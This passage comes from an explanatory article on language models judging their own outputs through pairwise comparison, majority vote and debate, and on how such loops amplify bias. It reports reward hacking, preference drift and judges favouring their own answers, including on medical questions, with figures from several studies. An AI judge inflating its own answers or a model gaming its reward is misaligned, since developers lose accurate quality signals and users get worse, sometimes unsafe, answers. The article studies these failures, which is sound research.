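# Preference drift in self-evaluation: how pairwise judges, debates and majority votes can reinforce their own biases

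## Self-evaluation by comparison, vote and debate

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, picking each piece partly at random from the likely continuations. Asked the same question ten times, it will usually give several different answers. In self-evaluation, the model that wrote the answers, a copy of it, or a closely related model also chooses among them. The model may compare the answers two at a time, or a short script may count which answer it gives most often. Several copies of the model may also debate the answer until they agree or another model judges the debate. These methods don't need an answer key, and developers use them both to pick the answer a user sees and to produce training material for the model's next version.

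The main attraction of self-evaluation is that it reduces the need for expensive human judgement. Training has long relied on human labels, which are correct answers written by people or their verdicts on which of two answers is better. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) points out that expert labels cost a great deal and that the supply of experts does not grow with demand. It adds that once a model matches or passes people in a field, human feedback may no longer carry enough information to improve it further.

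Automatic scoring is older than language-model judges, but it suits only some tasks. Measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a text shares with a reference text. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *From Generation to Judgment* that these measures do badly on open-ended work. Two good essays on the same subject, for example, may have few phrases in common. Where no trustworthy measure exists, *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) suggests comparing outputs with each other instead of grading each one on an absolute scale. It also cautions that nobody knows quite how biased an AI annotator might be.

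### Candidates, judges and rounds

A candidate is one of several answers that models generate for the same task. A judge is a model that states which of two or more candidates is better, or gives them scores. Li and colleagues write the whole operation as

$$R = J(C_1, \ldots, C_n)$$

where the C's are the candidates, J is the judge and R is the result. With one candidate the judgement is pointwise, with two it is pairwise, and with more it is listwise. The result may be a score for each candidate, a ranking, or just the name of the winner.

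In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use the word "verifier" only for evaluators that are guaranteed to be sound, such as a program that checks every step of a formal proof. A judge has no such guarantee. Its verdict is also model output and can be wrong for the same reasons as an answer.

A round is one cycle of generating candidates, evaluating them, and selecting or training on the result. In the training loop that Yang and colleagues describe, the updated model writes the candidates for the next round, so the candidates change as the model does. A developer who generates a batch of answers, filters it and trains on it once has run only one round, so errors that got through the filter do not compound over later rounds.

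### One maths question and one essay

One example is a maths question: a shop raises the price of a coat by 20 per cent, then cuts the new price by 20 per cent, and the coat now costs £96. What did it cost at first? The right answer is £100, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The tempting wrong answer is £96, which assumes that the two changes cancel out. Another example, which has no answer key, is an essay of about 400 words arguing whether schools should start an hour later.

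In a **pairwise comparison**, the judge receives a question and two candidate answers, labelled A and B, and is told to name the better one. It returns a letter, possibly with reasons. Suppose the correct answer is £100. A reaches it in two terse lines, while B reaches £96 in a clearly explained paragraph. A careful judge would redo the calculation and choose A, but the format doesn't require this check, so the judge may choose B for its presentation. If both candidates had answered £96, the judge would still have had to choose one, unless the instructions allowed it to declare a tie or reject both.

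In the essay comparison, the judge also reads two texts and outputs one letter, but it has to weigh argument, evidence and style against one another, and there is no calculation to check. Even the order of the essays can change the verdict. Li and colleagues describe the common precaution of running the judge twice, with the essays in swapped positions, and recording a tie if the verdicts disagree.

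A **majority vote** needs no judge for the maths question. The model answers it ten times. (A setting called temperature controls how random the writing is; near zero, the ten attempts would be almost identical and the vote pointless.) A script throws away the working and keeps the final numbers. Suppose £100 comes up four times, £96 three times, and £80, £92.16 and £115.20 once each. The vote returns £100, even though six attempts out of ten were wrong. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this procedure under the name self-consistency, and its formula is a plain count:

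$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Each of the N attempts adds one to the tally of its own final answer, and the answer with the largest tally wins.

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the intuition that many lines of reasoning lead to the same right answer, while faulty reasoning tends to produce different wrong ones. By that logic, a vote can succeed even with a model that is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30 per cent of the time, where the vote still finds the right answer if the wrong ones are diverse enough. But if six of the ten attempts make the cancelling-out mistake, £96 wins the vote. This is a false majority, where the most frequent answer is wrong, and it can't be detected from the tally alone.

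A plain vote doesn't work for the essay, because ten attempts produce ten different texts with one vote each. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes an extension for such tasks, Universal Self-Consistency, in which a language model picks the candidate most consistent with the others. The vote then becomes one model's judgment of how typical each essay is, so an excellent essay could lose for being unusual. Alternatively, several judges can each read two essays and vote on the better one. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) states the assumption behind such schemes, that agreement among the voters approximates quality as readers perceive it.

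In a **debate**, models see each other's work. Two copies of the model answer the coat question, one with £100 and the other with £96. Each then reads the other's answer and reasoning and writes a reply, for a fixed number of turns. If the debate goes well, one of the replies tests the £96 answer by raising £96 by 20 per cent to £115.20, then cutting that by 20 per cent to £92.16, which shows that £96 cannot have been the starting price. If it goes badly, the copy with the right answer abandons it after reading a confident explanation of the wrong one. The debate produces either a shared answer or, if the copies still disagree, a verdict from a judge that has read the exchange.

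With the essays, the debaters usually argue about which candidate is better. In ChatEval, for example, a group of language models discusses the candidates before reaching an assessment. The discussion can reveal a weakness that a single judge missed, but the opinions are then no longer independent. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives this as a reason to prefer separate votes to debate.

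### Choosing an answer versus training on it

All three protocols can run while the model is in use. The system might generate ten candidates, show the user one and discard the rest. Developers call the general method best-of-N, which means scoring N candidates and returning the top one. A majority vote is a version of it that uses agreement as the score. None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour and that training adjusts. If £96 wins, one user gets a wrong price. The same bias may well spoil the next answer too, but the first mistake doesn't make the second more likely, because the next question goes to the same model.

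A system may also repeat selection within one task by having the winning essay revised, comparing the revisions, and revising the new winner. Errors can accumulate in the essay over these rounds, but they don't carry over to later tasks.

Training is different because the verdict changes the model. A pseudo-label is an answer that the developers treat as correct though nobody has checked it. If the vote returns £96 and the model trains on that pseudo-label, the model becomes more likely to write £96, and the next vote is more lopsided. Yang and colleagues write that mislabelled samples are "not merely wasted but reinforced into the parameters". In self-rewarding training, where one model both writes and judges the candidates, the update also changes the judge.

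A method counts as training if it changes the model's weights, whether or not a user is waiting for an answer. Some systems train during use. For example, test-time reinforcement learning takes a majority vote among the model's answers to a new question, rewards answers that agree with the vote, and updates the weights.

The training method determines how a verdict changes the weights. The simplest method is **supervised fine-tuning**, in which the developers collect answers that passed the evaluation and adjust the weights to make the model more likely to write them. Supervised fine-tuning maximises the sum of log π(y|x) over the collected answers, where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. After a vote on the coat question, the developers would keep only the attempts that ended at the winning number.

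**Reinforcement learning** assigns a number, the reward, to each answer and adjusts the model's weights to raise the average reward. The reward might be a judge's mark out of ten for an essay, or 1 for agreeing with the majority and 0 for disagreeing. The model keeps writing new answers as it trains, so it can find any kind of text that gets a high reward, including kinds that the people who designed the reward didn't anticipate.

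**Direct preference optimisation**, or DPO, learns from pairs. Each pair holds a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and training maximises

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the constant β sets how tightly the formula ties the new model to the old one. Training should make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one than it was before the update. The formula suits a pairwise judge because it uses only which answer was preferred. It doesn't include how good that answer was, so a pair of dreadful essays is as valid an input as a pair of excellent ones.

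### True quality, judged quality and drift

True quality is how well a candidate does the task, as measured by an answer key, a working test or careful experts. Judged quality is how good the candidate is according to the judge, vote or debate. For the coat question, anyone with a calculator can tell the two apart. For the essay it is harder, because careful experts sometimes disagree and can themselves be swayed. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) says that when human experts judge medical answers, fluency, formatting or a confident tone can influence which answer wins, and the result can then move away from the clinical criteria the evaluation was supposed to capture.

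Preference drift is a growing gap, over rounds of selection or training, between what the signal prefers and true quality. If both kinds of quality are on the same scale, the gap in round t is

$$G_t = \text{average judged quality}_t - \text{average true quality}_t$$

and drift means that G keeps rising. A biased judge does not automatically produce drift. Imagine a judge that marks essays out of ten exactly as careful experts would, except that it adds two points to any essay over 500 words. Used only to choose among answers from an unchanging model, it favours padding today and favours it to the same degree next month. That is a fixed bias, and a developer who knows about it can correct for it.

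Suppose a model is trained on marks from a judge that gives essays over 500 words two points too many. In the first round, a fifth of the essays are that long, so the average mark is 0.4 points too high. Long essays win more often than they should, so the model learns to write them. In the next round, half the essays are long and the average mark is 1.0 point too high. When nine in ten are long, the error reaches 1.8 points. The judge stays the same throughout, but the model writes more of the essays that the judge overrates. In this invented example, the average error can never exceed two points. If the judge is the model being trained, however, its bonus for length may grow too, and that limit would no longer hold.

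True quality may even improve while this happens. For example, the essays could get better by half a point while their marks rise by two. A rising mark can therefore reflect real progress, drift, or both. Telling them apart requires an anchor outside the loop, which is something that stays fixed or that somebody checks.

"Preference drift" is not a settled technical term. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) uses it for shifts in a judge's preferences caused by its rubric, the written marking instructions. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), "drift" refers to human raters whose standards rise, so an unchanged product seems to get worse. The growing gap between judged and true quality mostly goes by other names. Yang and colleagues discuss it as bias amplification, where repeated feedback magnifies a model's existing flaws, and as reward hacking, where training on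 an imperfect stand-in for a goal leads to poor results on the goal itself. They also describe model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output lose the variety of the original data. Chen and colleagues add the self-confirming loop, in which the writer and the judge share weights and therefore mistakes. These concepts overlap, but reward hacking can happen with a judge unrelated to the writer, and model collapse can happen with no judge at all.

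Drift can arise in three ways. First, a comparison without an outside standard produces a winner even when every candidate is bad, and training then treats that winner as an example to imitate. Second, a judge or panel of voters that shares the candidates' biases approves their mistakes. One form of this shared bias is self-preference, where a judge unduly favours its own output. Third, when candidates lose diversity, there is little difference to compare, and a vote mostly counts copies of the same answer.

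## What a comparison between candidates measures

A pairwise judge returns only the name of a winner. After a few hundred verdicts, some candidates have won more often than others, and many pairs have never met. To turn such a record into a ranking, developers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each candidate one score, θ, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

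$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

The function σ is the same squashing function that appears in the DPO formula. With equal scores, each side wins half the time. A gap of 1 gives the stronger candidate a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent. The formula also runs backwards: if A wins a share p of its matches against B, the gap between them is ln(p/(1−p)). Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable, which are the scores that maximise

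$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} W_{ij} \ln \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

where W_ij counts the times that candidate i beat candidate j.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, are a running version of the same idea. Instead of fitting all the verdicts together, the system adjusts two ratings after each match. *SciArena* (2025), a platform that compares models on questions about scientific literature, gives the standard formulas:

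$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}, \qquad R_i' = R_i + K(S_i - E_i)$$

R is a rating, E is the expected result, and S is the actual result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss). The constant K sets how far one match can move a rating. If two essays both start at 1500 and K is 32, the winner moves to 1516 and the loser to 1484. The winner gains more than 16 points if the loser was rated higher, and fewer if the loser was rated lower. The order of the matches affects the final ratings, as *SciArena* warns, because each update starts from the ratings left by earlier matches. Match order doesn't affect a Bradley–Terry fit.

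### The missing zero point

In the Elo example, the winner gained exactly as many points as the loser lost. The average rating therefore stays at 1500 as long as no essays join or leave the pool, however good or bad the essays are.

The same is true of Bradley–Terry scores. Take three essays worth 60, 50 and 40 points, and another three worth 50, 40 and 30. On the Elo scale, a gap of ten points gives the better essay a 51.4 per cent chance of winning, and a gap of twenty gives it 52.9 per cent. The two groups have the same gaps, so they produce the same win rates. In general, adding a constant c to every score changes nothing:

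$$(\theta_A + c) - (\theta_B + c) = \theta_A - \theta_B$$

More verdicts make the estimates of the gaps more precise, but they can't show which of the two groups the essays belong to. If every essay in a batch got ten points worse from one round to the next, comparisons within each batch would look the same.

The software that fits the scores still has to choose a zero point. *Duel-Evolve* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the fit that penalises scores far from zero. This makes the solution unique and the fitted scores always average zero, so a score of +1 means "better than this pool's average". *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that trace faults in data, starts every system at 1500 and interprets a rating below 1500 as below-par performance against its fixed pool of tasks. It treats ratings as comparable between models only if the tasks, tools, prompt, budget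 and starting assumptions are the same.

### Five wins in a row

Comparing each new version of a model with the previous one might seem to solve the problem. Say a developer trains a model for five rounds, and each time the judge prefers the new version to its predecessor in 60 per cent of comparisons. Odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5 to 1, and under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply along the chain:

$$1.5^5 \approx 7.59, \qquad \frac{7.59}{1 + 7.59} \approx 0.88$$

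The fifth version should therefore beat the original about 88 per cent of the time. This figure is a prediction, because the two have never been compared directly, and it assumes that each model has one score that applies against every opponent. If the fifth version won only 55 per cent of direct comparisons, or even 45, all five earlier results could still be correct. Only a direct comparison can test the prediction, so the developer has to keep a frozen copy of the original.

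Even a result of 88 per cent would show only that the judge's preferences are consistent. A judge that always picks the longer essay would pass this test if each version wrote longer essays than the last.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) reports a short chain of this kind between real models. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, rated its own answers level with GPT-4o's and preferred GPT-4o's to Claude 3 Opus's 68 per cent of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should then also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time, but it won 72 per cent. The difference is small, and self-preference may have contributed to it because GPT-4-Turbo was judging its own answers.

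### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Preferences are transitive if A beating B and B beating C guarantees that A beats C. The Bradley–Terry model assumes transitivity, since it ranks candidates by a single score. A judge can still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even when applying a fixed rule with no randomness.

Imagine a judge that compares essays on argument, evidence and style, and picks whichever essay is better on two of the three.

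| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | A | B | C |
| Evidence | B | C | A |
| Style | C | A | B |

A beats B on argument and style. B beats C on argument and evidence, and C beats A on evidence and style. A writer who starts with C could revise it into B, then into A, then back into C, and the judge would prefer each revision to the version before it. The win rate would be 100%, but the final essay would be no better than the first.

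Xu and colleagues measured how often such cycles occur on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline model. For several trios of models, they had the judge compare each pair of answers to every instruction, twice in each order, and averaged the results. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the verdicts contradicted each other on 4 per cent of instructions when the three models differed clearly in ability, and on 8.5 per cent when all three were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21 to 23 per cent for every trio. Verdicts decided by coin toss would form a cycle 25 per cent of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was only slightly more consistent than chance.

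Both judges date from 2023. The problem looked milder at the level of whole models. Averaged over all the instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on 20 models contained no cycles, but smaller inconsistencies still affected the rankings. When Xu and colleagues used each model in turn as the baseline, only 20 per cent of the models kept the same rank throughout. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry to the results brought the ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on human votes, raising the rank correlation from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent.

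Cycles are easier to find when a judge compares many answers to one question, as in best-of-N selection. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, had GPT-4o compare ten answers per question. Its preferences contained at least one cycle for 64 per cent of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark and 38 per cent of the questions in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. These figures are compatible with the lower ones from Xu and colleagues, because ten answers contain 120 trios and a question is counted if any one of them forms a cycle.

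### Verdicts that change with the pair on show

Part of this incoherence comes from the order in which the judge sees the answers. Xu and colleagues found more cycles on instructions where swapping the answers changed a verdict. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles where order made no difference, so order can't fully explain them. The judge may also change its criteria from pair to pair. For example, it might compare two essays on evidence when only one cites studies, but on style when both do.

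*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test for both problems that uses no human labels. It has 650 questions with six candidate answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts per question and 19,500 in total. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, which is closer to self-evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six.

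The simpler of SAGE's two measures is the share of pairs on which swapping the order changes the outcome. If y_ij is 1 when the judge prefers answer i, −1 when it prefers answer j and 0 for a tie, then for each question

$$\text{IPI} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i<j} \mathbb{1}(y_{ij} \neq -y_{ji})$$

where IPI stands for intra-pair instability. The other measure, TOV (weak total order violation), is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that somebody would have to change to leave a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

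| Judge | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, easy | TOV, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 3.41 | 8.87 |
| Human annotators | 0.145 | 0.332 | 2.24 | 6.52 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of the 13 model judges that Feng and colleagues tested, but it gave inconsistent verdicts on a quarter of the hard pairs. GPT-5-Chat did so on well over two fifths. The human figures come from 20 graduate-level annotators on a sample of 50 questions. Different people judged the two orders of each pair, so those figures also include ordinary disagreement between people and don't show that a single careful reader would be less consistent than Gemini.

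Most of TOV comes from order effects, although it looks like a measure of cycles. Each pair with mismatched verdicts needs at least one change, whatever the final ranking. For Gemini on the hard set, these pairs account for 15 × 0.250 = 3.75 of the 4.08 changes per question, which leaves about a third of a change for contradictions between pairs. On this evidence, judging similar answers is unreliable mainly because the verdict depends on the order in which the developer presents them, and much less because of true cycles.

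Feng and colleagues suggest that a judge's criteria shift from pair to pair, which they call situational preference. To test this, they had a judge write its marking criteria once per question and apply them to every pair. Order reversals fell by 16.1 per cent and TOV by 11.0 per cent. This supports their explanation, but most of the inconsistency remained, so shifting criteria can only be part of the cause.

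If a judge's verdicts are inconsistent, some of them must be wrong, but consistent verdicts may all share the same fault. On 599 questions with known preferred answers, the less consistent judges tended to make more mistakes, with a rank correlation of about 0.89 between order reversals and error rate. However, a script that always chose the longer answer would get zero, the best possible score, on both SAGE measures.

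### How one choice hides a safety failing

A comparison also compresses several qualities into one verdict. *Preferred, Not Safer* shows directly what gets lost, because its evaluators, who were human clinicians, recorded both a choice and separate ratings. They made 26,804 blinded choices between answers from 13 language models and rated answers from −2 to +2 on qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness. A rating of −1 or below meant a clinically meaningful failure.

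The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, had a Bradley–Terry score of 0.82, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came next with 0.73. That gap implies that GPT-OSS would be preferred to Gemini about 52 per cent of the time. The preference scores don't show that clinicians gave GPT-OSS a failing mark for harmlessness in 18.0 per cent of ratings, against 7.2 per cent for Gemini. The models didn't all answer the same questions, so some of this difference may come from harder cases.

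The individual votes avoid that problem, since the same clinician rated both answers to the same question. In 46.0 per cent of votes, the clinician rated the winner no safer than the loser. Most of these were ties on safety, since clinicians chose an answer they had rated less safe in only 4.0 per cent of all votes. Choosing between tied answers on other grounds is reasonable, but the record is one win and one loss whether the two answers are equally safe or equally dangerous.

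Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. The two groups overlapped heavily because accurate answers are often clear too. A preference for clear writing can therefore be a good guide to quality for a long time and still fail on answers that are clear but wrong.

### When comparisons work better than scores

An absolute score has a zero point, at least in principle. A score of four out of ten can show that an essay is poor, which no comparison can do. But model judges often apply the scale inconsistently.

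*GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that judge pictures and videos. The judge either scored each item separately, with the higher score counting as its choice, or saw both items and chose directly. Qwen3-VL 8B matched human choices on image generation 49.1 per cent of the time with scores and 60.5 per cent with comparisons. On one image-editing test, the figures were 58.3 and 83.7 per cent. Its verdicts also varied less between repeated runs when it compared items. In the main results, comparison lowered accuracy only for a model that other developers had specially trained as an evaluator, from 75.0 to 73.3 per cent on the same editing test. The human labels in these tests were also choices between two items, which may favour a judge working in the same format.

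A judge comparing two candidates doesn't have to remember what a score of seven looks like. Comparisons suit cases where the differences are subtle and there is no clear threshold. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that 15 machine-learning practitioners preferred comparisons for nuanced or subjective criteria, and direct scores when they wanted clarity and control over individual items. The number of possible comparisons also grows quickly, from 45 pairs for ten candidates to 4,950 for a hundred.

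Imperfect comparisons can still be useful for self-evaluation. Hu and colleagues had Qwen2-72B write ten answers to each question and choose among them by comparing pairs. On HumanEval, this raised its accuracy from 57.9 per cent with a single answer to 61.0 per cent. Deleting a small set of contradictory verdicts, so that no cycles remained, raised it to 68.9 per cent. On MATH, the gains were smaller, from 72.8 to 74.7 and then 75.3 per cent. The model could recognise better answers than it typically wrote, but noise in its verdicts had hidden some of that ability.

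### Duel-Evolve and the co-scientist tournament

Karlekar and colleagues' Duel-Evolve system goes further by using comparisons to guide a search. One model both generates candidate solutions and judges them in pairs. The system fits Bradley–Terry scores to the verdicts and estimates how uncertain each score is. To choose the next pairs, it draws a random value from each candidate's range of plausible scores and matches the candidates with the highest draws, so most comparisons go to candidates that might be the best. The system then shows the model some of the leading candidates with their scores, the model writes new ones, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

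The search uses no answer key, but Karlekar and colleagues checked the final answers against one. On MathBench, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, Duel-Evolve reached 94 per cent, 20 percentage points above the strongest alternative. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it reached 37 per cent, over 12 points more than similar evolutionary methods. (The conference abstract of *Duel-Evolve* puts the second gain at over 11 points.) A model judging its own work therefore produced improvements in true quality, but on tasks with definite right answers, where seeing two solutions side by side may expose a mistake in one of them, a help that essays don't offer. The model's weights never change, so the experiment can't show what would happen if the model trained on its own verdicts.

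Google's Co-Scientist uses a tournament to rank hypotheses about questions whose answers nobody knows yet. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how several agents built on Google's Gemini models propose, criticise and revise these hypotheses. A ranking agent compares the hypotheses in pairs, partly through simulated scientific debates, and the results update their Elo ratings. Gottweis and colleagues divided the hypotheses for 203 research goals into ten groups by when they were created. Both the best rating and the average of the top ten rose from the earliest group to the latest.

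By itself, that rise shows only that a Gemini-based judge preferred later Gemini-based hypotheses to earlier ones. Gottweis and colleagues therefore also ran the system on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. Answers with higher Elo ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the ratings track correctness on exam-style questions. It is less certain that they also track the value of a new hypothesis, because a hypothesis can be plausible and well argued but false.

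The evidence on open research problems is more limited. Independent experts, who didn't know which system had produced each hypothesis, rated Co-Scientist's proposals highest for novelty and impact across 11 research goals. Laboratory experiments also supported some of its proposals, including drug candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia. But scientists helped select those candidates, so the experiments can't isolate the tournament's contribution.

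## Biases and errors that judges share with the answers they judge

Self-preference, a judge's undue favour for its own output, can be written as the difference between two rates:

$$\text{self-preference} = P(\text{judge picks its own answer}) - P(\text{its own answer is better})$$

Suppose a judge compares 100 of its own answers with another model's and picks its own 80 times. If an answer key shows that its own answer was better in 70 of the 100 pairs, its self-preference is 10 percentage points. If its own answer was better in 80, its self-preference is zero. The win rate alone can't show whether the judge is biased, because it is 80 per cent in both cases and a strong model should win often.

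Even the corrected figure is a net result. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split it into two parts:

$$\text{self-preference} = (1-a)\,h - a\,(1-l)$$

Here a is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better. The judge picks its own answer at rate l when that answer is better and at rate h when it is worse. With a = 0.7, l = 0.95 and h = 0.45, the judge gains 13.5 points from undeserved wins and loses 3.5 by rejecting its own better answers, for the net 10 points in the example. A judge could also score zero by making many errors of both kinds that cancel out. If a model learns from its own verdicts, h matters most, because each undeserved win rewards the worse answer.

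### Tasks with an answer key

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The tasks were competition mathematics (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programs (MBPP+). To check whether a model was right to prefer its own answer, they looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

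When the stronger models voted for their own answers, they were usually right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on MATH500, that answer was correct 96.6 per cent of the time. Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tasks. But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its opponent was right, it still chose its own answer 86 per cent of the time on MATH500 and 73 per cent on MMLU. Weaker models tended to make this error less often.

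Both findings can hold because a strong model is seldom wrong. For example, a model might be right in 95 of 100 such pairs and pick its own answer in all 95, but also pick its own answer in four of the five pairs where it is wrong. Then 95 of its 99 votes for itself would be correct, yet it would have approved four of its five mistakes. A stronger judge makes fewer bad verdicts overall, but it may be poor at catching the mistakes it still makes.

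### The same question with another model's wrong answer

A rate of 86 per cent doesn't prove that authorship matters. A model that can't solve a problem may be fooled just as easily by another model's wrong solution. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues took questions on which the judge's own answer was the worse one and replaced it with a losing answer from a different model, the proxy. The opponent's answer stayed the same. They then measured

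$$\Delta = s(\text{own answer}) - s(\text{proxy answer})$$

where s is the probability that the judge votes for the answer against that opponent. Say a judge gives its own £96 answer to the coat question a 50 per cent chance against a correct answer of £100. If it gives another model's £96 answer a 44 per cent chance, only six points depend on who wrote the answer.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to the experiments of four earlier studies, with 37,448 evaluation pairs in all. On average, the proxy accounted for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference that the original method measured, and 10.4 per cent remained. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The remainder varied a great deal between models:

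| Judge and task | Vote for own losing answer | Excess over proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The larger open models often kept a clear preference for their own answers, although the Qwen figure comes from only 20 wrong answers. GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own losing summaries than for those of other models. The percentages here are average vote probabilities, so they aren't directly comparable with the verdict counts of Chen and colleagues.

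The proxy is an imperfect match for the judge's answer because, although both lost to the same opponent, one may have lost by much more than the other. The results stayed much the same when Roytburg and colleagues used only proxies that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, so poor matching is a less likely explanation for them.

The 89.6 per cent figure is more reassuring for leaderboards than for self-training. On a leaderboard, a judge that accepts mistakes equally often from every model gives its own developer no unfair advantage. In self-training, the model's mistakes still become training examples when the judge accepts them, even if it would have accepted the same mistakes from another model.

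### Rankings of medical answers

Without an answer key, researchers can compare how different judges rate the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked about patient care. It then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst, with the answers unnamed and shown in random order. The main measure is the average rank that the other seven models gave an answer, minus the rank that its own model gave it. A positive number means that the model ranked its own answer closer to first than the others did on average.

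| Judge | Places gained by own answer | Own answer's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 18.8% |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Their win rates by their own verdicts would alone have given a different picture of this bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above nearly all competitors, but the other judges also put them second on average, so its gain of 0.97 places was close to the largest possible. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. The Qwen models usually judged their own answers worse than their competitors',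 but still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

Scores could also mislead. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them more than two places higher. A strict judge can do both if it scores the competing answers even lower.

The effect barely changed when Ansari and colleagues removed the marking criteria, and it stayed the same when they corrected for the order of the answers. It was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, when the models judged simulated consultations with patients. The main weakness is that the measure compares each model's ranking of its own answer with the rankings of the seven outside judges. If those judges undervalue an answer that its own model ranks correctly, the measure counts the difference as self-preference. Physicians had not finished checking the rankings, so nobody can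 yet tell how often that happened.

### Models that favour other models' answers

Not all models prefer their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the answers of 20 other models to 100 requests from AlpacaEval. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points out of ten. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. As a baseline, it also compared pairs of equally good answers that it hadn't written.

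Eight models picked their own answers more often than the baseline predicted, nine picked them less often, and three showed no clear difference. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answers 31 percentage points more often than predicted, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 23 points less often.

These results depend on whether the paired answers really were equal. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by more than the 0.25-point threshold for equality on just over half of the answers they scored. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have been too hard on its own answers, or it may have noticed faults that both scorers missed. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, the method agreed with human experts about which pairs were equal 79.8 per cent of the time, which is respectable but leaves enough error to affect the results for models near zero.

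### Comparisons, scores and checklists

Developers sometimes replace an overall verdict with a rubric of yes-or-no criteria, hoping that narrow questions leave less room for bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 models. They began with two benchmarks where a program determines the correct verdict. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with tests. Their measure is a ratio:

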